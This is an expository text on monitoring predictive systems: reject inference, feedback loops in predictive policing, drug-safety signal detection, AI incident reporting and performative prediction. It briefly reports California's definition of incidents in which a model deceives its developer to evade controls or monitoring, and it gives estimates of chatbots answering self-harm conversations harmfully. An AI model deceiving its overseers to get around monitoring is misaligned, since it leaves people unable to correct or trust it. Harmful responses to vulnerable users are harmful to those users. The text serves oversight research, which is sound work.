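Lenders have long tried to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict the risk of rejected ones, and labels those above a cut-off as defaults. If the model is wrong about rejected applicants, its wrong labels go into the next model's training data.

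A method called parcelling adds a margin for unseen risk. Suppose 10% of accepted borrowers in one score range defaulted. The lender might assume that rejected applicants in the same range are riskier and label 15% of them as defaults. This can work if 15% is about right, but the extra five points come from the lender's judgement, not from data.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check such methods because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Few earlier studies had such data. Most tested their methods on accepted applicants, which Kozodoi and colleagues found misleading. Their own reject inference method performed better than the alternatives, but they concluded that reject inference in general can improve credit models only modestly.

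They found more value in correcting the evaluation. Their Bayesian method keeps the real labels of accepted applicants and repeatedly draws possible labels for rejected ones, using prior estimates of their default rates. It then averages the model's performance over the draws. Using this average to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. The method's weakness for monitoring is its reliance on the prior estimates. If the lender takes them from the model it is checking and never updates them, the result will not reflect a new kind of default among rejected applicants.

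### Accepting a few cases at random

A lender can observe outcomes for applicants its model would refuse by approving some of them at random. Suppose the model would refuse 10,000 applicants a year, and the lender approves a random 2% of them. If 60 of these 200 borrowers default, the estimated default rate among all 10,000 is 30%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Because the lender chose them at random with a known probability (the propensity), it knows that each should count 50 times and that no unrecorded reason influenced the choice.

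The lender loses money on the 60 defaults in exchange for the information. It can reduce this loss by approving more applicants just below the cut-off and fewer of the riskiest, as long as every applicant has some chance of approval and the lender records that chance. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies the worst losses that could go unseen when outcomes are only partly observed, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost.

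A lender can approve some loans at random and treat the losses as a research expense, but a court can't release a dangerous defendant just to learn the outcome. Hospitals are in between, since they can't justify random biopsies but might offer a second scan to a random sample of unflagged patients. If decision-makers rule out random acceptance for a whole group of cases, any estimate of the model's error rate for that group depends on assumptions.

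### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Selective labels do more damage when a model retrains on them, because each version then determines which labels the next one learns from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this loop for lenders that retrain their models only on the applicants they accepted. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed it for software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and the software uses these new records to send more patrols to the same places.

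The model is an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in neighbourhood B. Every day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate there and, if one is found, adds another ball of the same colour.

If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, patrols should be split equally, but the split settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so A might end up with 5% of the patrols or 95%.

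If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, splitting patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them. But once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it supplies 54.8% of newly recorded crimes, because it has both more patrols and more crime per patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%. With such similar crime rates, this would take extremely long. If A and B started with equal records, B would have only about 80% of the patrols by the time A's record had grown a millionfold.

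Patrols become concentrated in one neighbourhood faster when the differences between neighbourhoods are larger and when old records are dropped sooner. Simulations of patrols in Oakland used past police records and separate estimates of drug use. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. When old records were gradually dropped, almost all simulated patrols went to the first neighbourhood within 1,000 days, compared with the 61% it would have received in proportion to estimated drug use.

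Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. For Oakland's two neighbourhoods with the most records, the correct share for the busier one was 56.7%. If reports and police discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%. The error is this small if residents' reports reflect the true crime rate everywhere, which the researchers doubt.

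Their correction discards crimes that police discover in a neighbourhood in proportion to how often they patrol it. If police go to neighbourhood A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, the software then adds records for both neighbourhoods at the same average speed, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This is a form of inverse propensity weighting in which the propensity is the chance of a patrol. Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction.

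In the urn simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The researchers also tested it on PredPol, a program that Los Angeles police were using at the time, by filtering the program's input data. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected program's predictions varied widely between runs. With the correction, they stayed near the right ratio but were still noisy.

The correction works only if officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and if every neighbourhood has some chance of a patrol. In the simulation, a weighted coin toss decided where officers went each day. PredPol normally sent officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime, so areas that never reach the top of the list have no discoveries to reweight.

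## Finding harms through voluntary reports

The methods so far start from a known outcome, such as a loan default or a missed cancer, but drug regulators often don't know which harm to look for. Studies before a drug's approval generally include no more than 3,000 people (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will therefore probably be discovered only after the drug is on sale.

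Drug regulators invite doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected harms, then search the reports for unexpected patterns. This is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs in use. Several groups want a similar system for AI, because users may notice harms that a company never thought to measure.

### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

A reporting system has no record of the people who took a drug without trouble, so it can't show what share of users came to harm. Analysts instead compare the reports for one drug with the reports for every other drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains 10,000 reports, and 200 of them concern one drug:

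| | Liver injury | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 (*a*) | 180 (*b*) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 (*c*) | 9,700 (*d*) | 9,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the shares of reports that name the harm:

PRR = *a*/(*a* + *b*) ÷ *c*/(*c* + *d*) = 10% ÷ 1.02% = 9.8.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = (20/180) ÷ (100/9,700) = 10.8.

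Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) give the usual thresholds in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. For the PRR, analysts look for at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. For the ROR, they look for at least three (sometimes five) reports and a 95% interval entirely above 1. The example passes both tests easily, with a chi-square of about 126 and an interval from 6.5 to 17.8.

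Even this simple calculation can detect harms earlier. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied the PRR to vaccine reports from the Australian state of Victoria. The ratio crossed the threshold for fever 15 days before the actual alert, and for allergic reactions 11 days before. Apart from these two known problems, it crossed the threshold during only two weeks, both at the start of the 2011 season. The researchers already knew which problems to look for, so a live system that searched for every possible reaction would probably raise more false alarms.

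### Taming small counts

A large database contains thousands of drugs and harms, and most drug-harm pairs have very few reports. For these pairs, a single report can produce a very large ratio. *Seizures Risk Related to Atypical Antipsychotics* notes that the PRR and ROR may give false positives when reports are few, and that Bayesian methods are more stable.

These methods start from the number of reports expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated. In the example, 2% of all reports concern the drug and 120 reports name liver injury, so the expected number naming both is 2.4. The observed number is 20, which is 8.3 times as many. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, here 3.1. An IC of zero means the count is as expected, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

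A common version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number. This barely changes the ratio for the 20 reports in the example, which falls from 8.3 to 7.1. But if another drug had one report of a harm and an expected number of 0.02, its ratio would fall from 50 to 2.9. Analysts usually require the lower end of the IC's 95% interval to be above zero, which corresponds to a ratio above 1. Converted to a ratio, the lower end is about 4.3 for the 20 reports and 0.2 for the single report, so only the 20 reports pass. Two more reports of the second drug's harm would raise its lower end to 1.6, so the method can still detect a rare reaction after only three reports.

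The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is similar, but it uses the whole database to set how strongly to pull extreme ratios towards the typical value. The usual threshold is a lower end of at least 2 for its 90% interval.

### How reporting habits distort the ratios

People report only some of the harms that occur. If they report 5% of every kind of harm for every drug, the PRR stays the same, because under-reporting reduces all four cells of the table by the same proportion. The ratio changes when some combinations of drug and harm are more likely to be reported than others. For example, heart attacks are common, so a doctor may not suspect the drug or report the heart attack.

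Publicity can instead inflate the PRR. If news coverage raises the number of liver injury reports for the drug from 20 to 40, the PRR rises from 9.8 to 17.8, even though the drug is no more dangerous. Publicity can also increase reports for similar products. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, people reported muscle breakdown more often for other drugs in its class. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend plotting the ratio over time to see whether it rose before or after the publicity. They also note that recent studies have found this bias less important than previously thought.

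Many reports of a side effect for one drug can also hide the same side effect in another drug. This is called masking. Suppose the database also contains 2,000 reports about a well-known drug, and half of them name liver injury. The share of reports naming liver injury among all drugs other than the first rises from 1.02% to 9.3%, and the first drug's PRR falls from 9.8 to 1.1. Analysts can check for masking by removing the well-known drug's reports and recalculating the PRR. Reports of a drug's own common side effects can also hide a rarer one. If patients had added 800 reports of nausea for the first drug to the original database, liver injury would make up only 2% of that drug's reports, and its PRR would fall just below the threshold of 2.

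### Why a signal is not an estimate of risk

Suppose a million people take each of two drugs, and each drug has 20 reports of liver injury. The first drug has 180 reports of other harms, while the second has 1,980. Against the same background, the PRR is 9.8 for the first drug and 0.98 for the second. If people report liver injury equally often for both, the risk of liver injury is the same. The first drug has a higher ratio only because it has fewer reports of other harms.

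To calculate a rate, analysts need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use that could have led to harm. *Early Safety Findings Among Persons Aged ≥60 Years* estimates that between August 2023 and March 2024, about 7.2 million older Americans received one company's vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and 3.4 million received another's. If each vaccine had 20 reports of the same reaction, there would be 2.8 reports per million people vaccinated for the first and 5.9 for the second. These rates would still measure how often the reaction was reported, which may differ from how often it occurred.

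A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. Investigators check whether the reaction is already known, remove duplicate reports and read the case histories. They look at whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient quit the drug and returned when the patient resumed it. They also consider whether the illness the drug treats could have caused the symptoms. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, for instance, so reports of pancreatitis among people who take a diabetes drug don't show that the drug caused it.

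Cutroneo and colleagues describe studies that compared disproportionality ratios with risks measured in other studies and found only weak to moderate correlations. They also describe a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused a harm. Such errors can cause unjustified alarm and make real signals harder to notice. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents a guideline intended to reduce them.

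### Active surveillance

Voluntary reports work best for rare, striking reactions that people readily connect to a drug or vaccine. For more common illnesses, regulators need records of everyone who received it, including those who stayed well. In 1990 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and four health-care organisations set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to later diagnoses. It grew to cover more than nine million people at a time (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*).

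The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield showed the need for faster checks. It became available in late 1998, and by July 1999 voluntary reports suggested that it caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Studies later found that the risk was more than 20 times higher 3 to 14 days after vaccination. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before the manufacturer withdrew it. Researchers later replayed old Datalink records week by week and found that weekly tests would have detected the problem relatively easily.

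The first weekly tests used a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence as cases arrive, like a CUSUM chart. The user had to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, and the result could depend on that choice. Suppose statisticians expect 100 seizures among vaccinated children and doctors record 120. A test for a 20% increase gives a score of about 1.9 (120 × ln 1.2 − 20), which favours an increase, but a test for a doubling gives about −17 (120 × ln 2 − 100), which favours no increase.

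The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If doctors record *c* cases and statisticians expected μ, the score when *c* is above μ is

*c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ).

The control limit accounts for repeated checks up to a planned end date and is usually between about 3 and 4 for a 5% false alarm rate. The score of 1.9 for 120 seizures would not trigger an alarm, but 140 seizures would give a score of 7.1 and trigger one.

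*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of maxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen because they should be harmless.

The Datalink's live monitoring detected a seizure risk from ProQuad, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that US regulators licensed in 2005. Weekly monitoring showed more seizures among vaccinated children, mostly 7 to 10 days after the injection. Further analysis estimated the risk at 1.98 times that of children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). *Varicella vaccination in Europe* records that the US vaccine advisory committee dropped its preference for the combined vaccine in 2008, about three years after licensing.

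Active surveillance can also ease concerns raised by voluntary reports. After US regulators licensed a meningitis vaccine in 2005, voluntary reports described a small cluster of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The Datalink showed no increase among vaccinated people, and vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study.

### Self-controlled designs

People who choose a vaccine may be healthier or more cautious than those who don't. A self-controlled design avoids this problem by comparing the same people at different times. For example, if 30 people in a vaccinated group had a stroke in the first 21 days after vaccination and 20 had one in the next 21 days, the rate was 1.5 times as high in the first period. Differences between people that stay the same over the six weeks, such as sex or a chronic illness, can't explain this ratio, but a change in the season or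 a wave of infections could.

The choice of comparison period can also affect the result. US regulators authorised updated COVID-19 vaccines on 31 August 2022. On 13 January 2023 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that the Datalink had raised an alarm about strokes in people aged 65 and over during the 21 days after Pfizer's updated vaccine. The Datalink had compared these people with others who were 22 to 42 days past their vaccination. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* notes that the stroke rate in the comparison group was lower than among people without the updated vaccine. That low rate could have made the rate in the first 21 days look high even if the vaccine caused no strokes.

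The signal weakened over the next eight weeks, and other monitoring systems didn't detect it. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* reports that it stopped being statistically significant as more data accumulated. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* then studied the question with a self-controlled design. The signal was worth investigating, but the first ratio would have misled anyone who treated it as the vaccine's risk.

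### What reports about AI medical devices contain

US law requires the manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 of these reports in the FDA's public database, dated 2010 to 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices.

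Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown shows a lower but still high concentration, with the four most-reported product types accounting for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. A system that identifies microbes had 319, and an app-based blood glucose monitor had 275. The researchers warn that these manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't show how often anyone used the devices.

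Many reports also lacked basic information:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

If a report doesn't give a location, an investigator can't tell whether a model is failing at one hospital or everywhere. A missing date also makes it hard to connect a failure to a software update.

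The database classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, but these categories were also unreliable. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report blamed the device. A manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. A heart-rate monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had failed to reach staff.

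Even complete reports would miss some of the most important AI failures, because these are patterns across many patients. If a model gives 100 patients an 80% chance each of having a disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly miscalibrated. No single patient's report could reveal this, since an 80% prediction may still have been reasonable for a patient who turns out not to have the disease. Single reports can't reveal concept shift, input shift or bias against a group either. Doctors who find a tool useless may also just ignore it without reporting anything.

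Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers submit an update every three months if they have changed the training data or the conditions in which the device operates, and that they check whether similar patients get different results. These measures would collect information that case reports can't, but they still depend on manufacturers noticing the changes.

### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the name algorithmovigilance for a version of pharmacovigilance that covers algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues work out what it could involve:

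| Drug-safety practice | Proposed AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Study the drug after approval in larger and more varied groups | Test the model at other hospitals, at later dates and in other kinds of clinic |
| Record the drug, dose and batch in each report | Record the model version, hardware, software and events before the error |
| Use a shared medical vocabulary | Use shared terms for data, models and performance measures |
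| Stop the drug, then give it again | Reproduce the error, then remove parts of the system to find the cause |
| List side effects by seriousness and frequency | List known failures by seriousness and frequency |

Testing the cause of a harm may be easier with AI than with drugs. Doctors can rarely give a patient a drug again after a dangerous reaction, but engineers can run the same input through a saved model repeatedly if they have the exact version, the full input and any other software involved. Ranking failures by frequency is much harder because it requires exposure data, which case reports lack.

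There is still little research on how such monitoring works in practice. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies or reports on clinical AI after its development. Only some of these covered live monitoring, and most of the live evidence came from high-income countries, with an emphasis on radiology.

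### A reporting system for general-purpose AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a reporting system for AI beyond medicine. They reviewed studies of existing systems in health, transport and digital security, then compared 11 systems. Their design has five main features:

- **Reportable events:** The system starts with a narrow set of severe incidents, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, so that minor complaints don't overwhelm the agency.
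- **Regular revision:** The agency updates the list as it learns about new risks.
- **Legal protection:** Companies that report promptly and honestly receive some protection from penalties. The US aviation system offers similar protection to people who report near misses.
- **Mandatory and voluntary reports:** Core developers have to report severe incidents, while users and other businesses can report anything they notice.
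- **Access to data:** Agencies share reports with each other, and outside researchers can study anonymised versions.

A disproportionality analysis compares one harm with a background of all the others. With the narrow start, the database would contain only severe incidents, which would make a poor background. Voluntary reports could supply a better one if the agency sorted them into the same categories as the mandatory reports.

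An operator could use the same arithmetic on the complaints it receives. Suppose a new version of a chatbot has 200 complaints, 20 of them about dangerous medical advice, while earlier versions have 9,800 complaints, 100 of them about such advice. The PRR is again 9.8. That would be a good reason to read the 20 conversations, although the higher share might be due to a news story or to more people asking medical questions.

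People can notice problems that software misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But someone had to notice those incidents to report them. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system depends on people recognising harm when it happens, and that it can't show how large a risk is without usage data.

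### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's ingredients usually stay the same for years, so reports from different months concern the same product. An AI company can change its model, instructions or safety filters from one week to the next, and may not announce the change. By the time enough reports accumulate to cross a threshold, the version that caused them may no longer be in use. If the reports don't record the version, an analyst can't tell a new fault from an old one.

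Drug studies also need people or periods without exposure. General-purpose AI systems have billions of users, many of them daily. A self-controlled study of a daily chatbot user has no obvious unexposed period, and people who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in many ways. Comparing users before and after an update is more practical if the company doesn't release the update to everyone at once. Even then, researchers need an outcome to compare, and a chatbot's operator usually doesn't have one.

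Users may also fail to notice that anything went wrong. Someone who develops a rash after taking a new pill has a symptom and a likely cause, but someone who receives bad legal advice or flattery from a chatbot often has neither. Such harms would be missing from the reports no matter how easy the company made reporting.

### Separating harm from exposure

There is no comprehensive official system for reporting AI incidents, so researchers often use public databases, which take most of their incidents from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and publishes reviewed cases, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically. A rising count in either database could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention.

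Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these explanations. They first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate the amount of harm and the amount of exposure in two periods, and compare the two trends:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
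| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

When an authoritative source exists, they use its figures. Otherwise they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, they make no estimate and call the trend unclassifiable.

Their main case study is about how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users sought support. The incident databases were of little use for this. An AI tool that searched the AI Incident Database found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 figures were so high because two entries summarised very large numbers of people or chatbots. After removing duplicates and summaries from the OECD's results, the researchers were left with one case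 in 2024 and four in 2025.

They therefore combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's published figures on conversations about self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, so harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "Mitigating", with medium confidence. After allowing for uncertainty, they give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. The name "Mitigating" could mislead readers, because the estimated number of bad responses still grew by 1.6 million.

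The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the estimated share of bad responses. Errors in the number of conversations cancel out in the harm per conversation, so the improvement comes entirely from the estimated share. That share comes from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, but the researchers applied it to every chatbot and every relevant conversation. It could have been very different for teenagers using companion chatbots. The estimate also doesn't try to count acts of self-harm, only bad responses.

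### Classifying incidents by phase

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose six phases for a type of AI incident, based on how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each phase suggests a different response. For example, rare incidents call for early-warning monitoring, while rapid expansion may call for mandatory reporting. They adjust incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then look for lasting changes.

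The researchers could check the method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The AI Incident Database had at most four incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant match. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

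Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should assign the phases, using the database as one of several sources. They show how someone who knows the industry could work out from the incident reports when companies expanded or stopped their tests in California. This is plausible, but the researchers had already analysed the official collision records, so it wasn't a blind test.

The two frameworks can disagree about similar harms. Mengesha and colleagues found too little evidence to classify the trend in deepfake scams. Abraham and colleagues studied deepfake incidents more broadly and concluded that they had been endemic and unmitigated since March 2022. They measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, which is weak evidence of how many deepfakes people made or saw. Their six-phase rules gave the label "endemic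 and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" as the more cautious label because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk.

An operator with its own usage logs can apply the approach of Mengesha and colleagues more easily than the phases, because it has the exposure figure that those researchers lacked. The phases are better suited to a government that has to decide how to respond to a harm across many companies. Neither approach can correct for harms that nobody records.

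### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on news coverage, but the main AI laws cover a limited set of events. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the laws define these events. The table gives the position in December 2026:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
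| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents of the same kinds | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

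The EU dates for high-risk systems reflect a postponement that took effect in July 2026, described in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's deadline and starting date.

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), that leads to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must report such deception even if nobody has yet been harmed, whereas the EU's definition covers only incidents that have already caused harm.

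Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities and nobody is required to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. Outside researchers therefore can't use these reports to calculate a PRR or a rate of harm. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe together and the person becomes seriously ill, the incident would normally fall outside the California and New York definitions. It could count as a serious incident under the EU rules for general-purpose models, but the company can report it only if it learns of the illness.

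## How predictions change the outcomes they predict

A model's prediction can change the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. Such a prediction can be accurate and still do harm. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and brought the idea of performativity into machine learning. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I apologise" is called performative because saying it performs the act.

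### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of cases and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues let that distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes once people are acting on that model's predictions. The rule that links each model to its distribution is the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that follow from its own use:

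PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it has produced, so that retraining on those data returns the same model:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_PS).

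An operator can check stability by comparing all the candidate models on one set of data, but checking optimality would require testing each candidate on the data that would result from using it.

Suppose a lender predicts the number of defaults per 100 loans and charges higher interest rates when it predicts more defaults. Higher rates push more borrowers into default, so defaults average 10 plus half the predicted number. The lender trains its first model on old data in which defaults averaged 10, then retrains whenever new outcomes arrive.

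| Published prediction | Average defaults | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 (the limit) | 20 | 0 |

Each retraining halves the error, and the average error is zero when the lender publishes 20. But defaults have by then risen from 15 to 20, twice the level they would be at if the lender published 0. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would show steady improvement while the harm grew.

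With squared error as the loss, 20 is performatively optimal as well as stable, so reaching the optimum wouldn't help the extra borrowers who default. To help them, the loss has to include the harm from defaults. Suppose the lender adds 10 points to the squared error for each default per 100 loans. Apart from random variation, publishing 20 then gives a loss of 200, all from defaults. Publishing 10 gives the lowest possible loss, 175, of which 150 comes from defaults and 25 from squared error. Retraining would still lead to 20, because the number of defaults is fixed in data the lender has already collected, so the extra term doesn't affect the choice of model. To reach the optimum, the lender would have to publish a prediction it knows is too low, which could be hard to defend to anyone who relies on it.

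The optimum can also be undesirable when accuracy is the only goal. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues has two equally large groups of pupils. If no predictions were published, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would pass an exam. For each percentage point that a published prediction is above or below 50%, the group's pass rate rises or falls by 0.2 points. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the resulting pass rates. Predictions of about 83% and 17% have a slightly lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the resulting pass rates are about 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions move both pass rates further from 50%, which makes individual results easier to predict.

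### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under three conditions:

- **Smooth loss:** The slope of the loss (its gradient with respect to θ) changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- **Strongly convex loss:** The loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ, so each distribution has a single best model.
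- **Limited sensitivity:** Changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If *G*(θ) is the result of retraining on data from *D*(θ), then for any two models

‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

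When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each retraining brings any two starting models closer together. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5. This matches the table, where the distance to 20 falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

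If defaults instead rose by 1.2 for each point of the prediction, the lender would publish 10, then 22, then 36.4, and never reach a stable point. The other conditions matter too. For a smooth loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates forever between two extreme models, however weakly predictions influence outcomes.

Under similar conditions, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when the model has a weak influence on the data. When the influence is strong, stable models "can be far from optimal" (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021). *Outside the Echo Chamber*, the paper that gives this warning, proposes minimising performative risk directly, which requires further assumptions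 about the loss and how the model changes the data.

The theorem also describes models by their parameters, which suits a simple formula better than a neural network. Two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, and people who see only the predictions would react to both in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates risk and stability so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

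### Changes to outcomes and changes to cases

A prediction can affect an outcome without changing the inputs it was based on. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The help can't alter pupils' past grades, but it can raise their chance of graduating. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) calls this outcome performativity. It is a concept shift that the model itself causes, so monitors that check only the inputs miss it.

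A model can also influence who appears in the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital triage system that changes the pattern of patient arrivals, which is an input shift.

People may also change how they present themselves, which researchers call strategic classification. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have few credit cards and a default rate of 5%, and another 1,000 have many cards and a default rate of 15%. Applicants learn that the lender's model penalises having many cards, so half of the second group close enough accounts to join the first. The group with few cards now has 1,500 members and a default rate of 8.3%, although nobody's chance of repaying has changed. An input monitor would detect the shift, but importance weighting with the old default rates would give an overall rate of 7.5%, when the true rate is still 10%.

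### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, while a self-defeating one makes it less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case of each.

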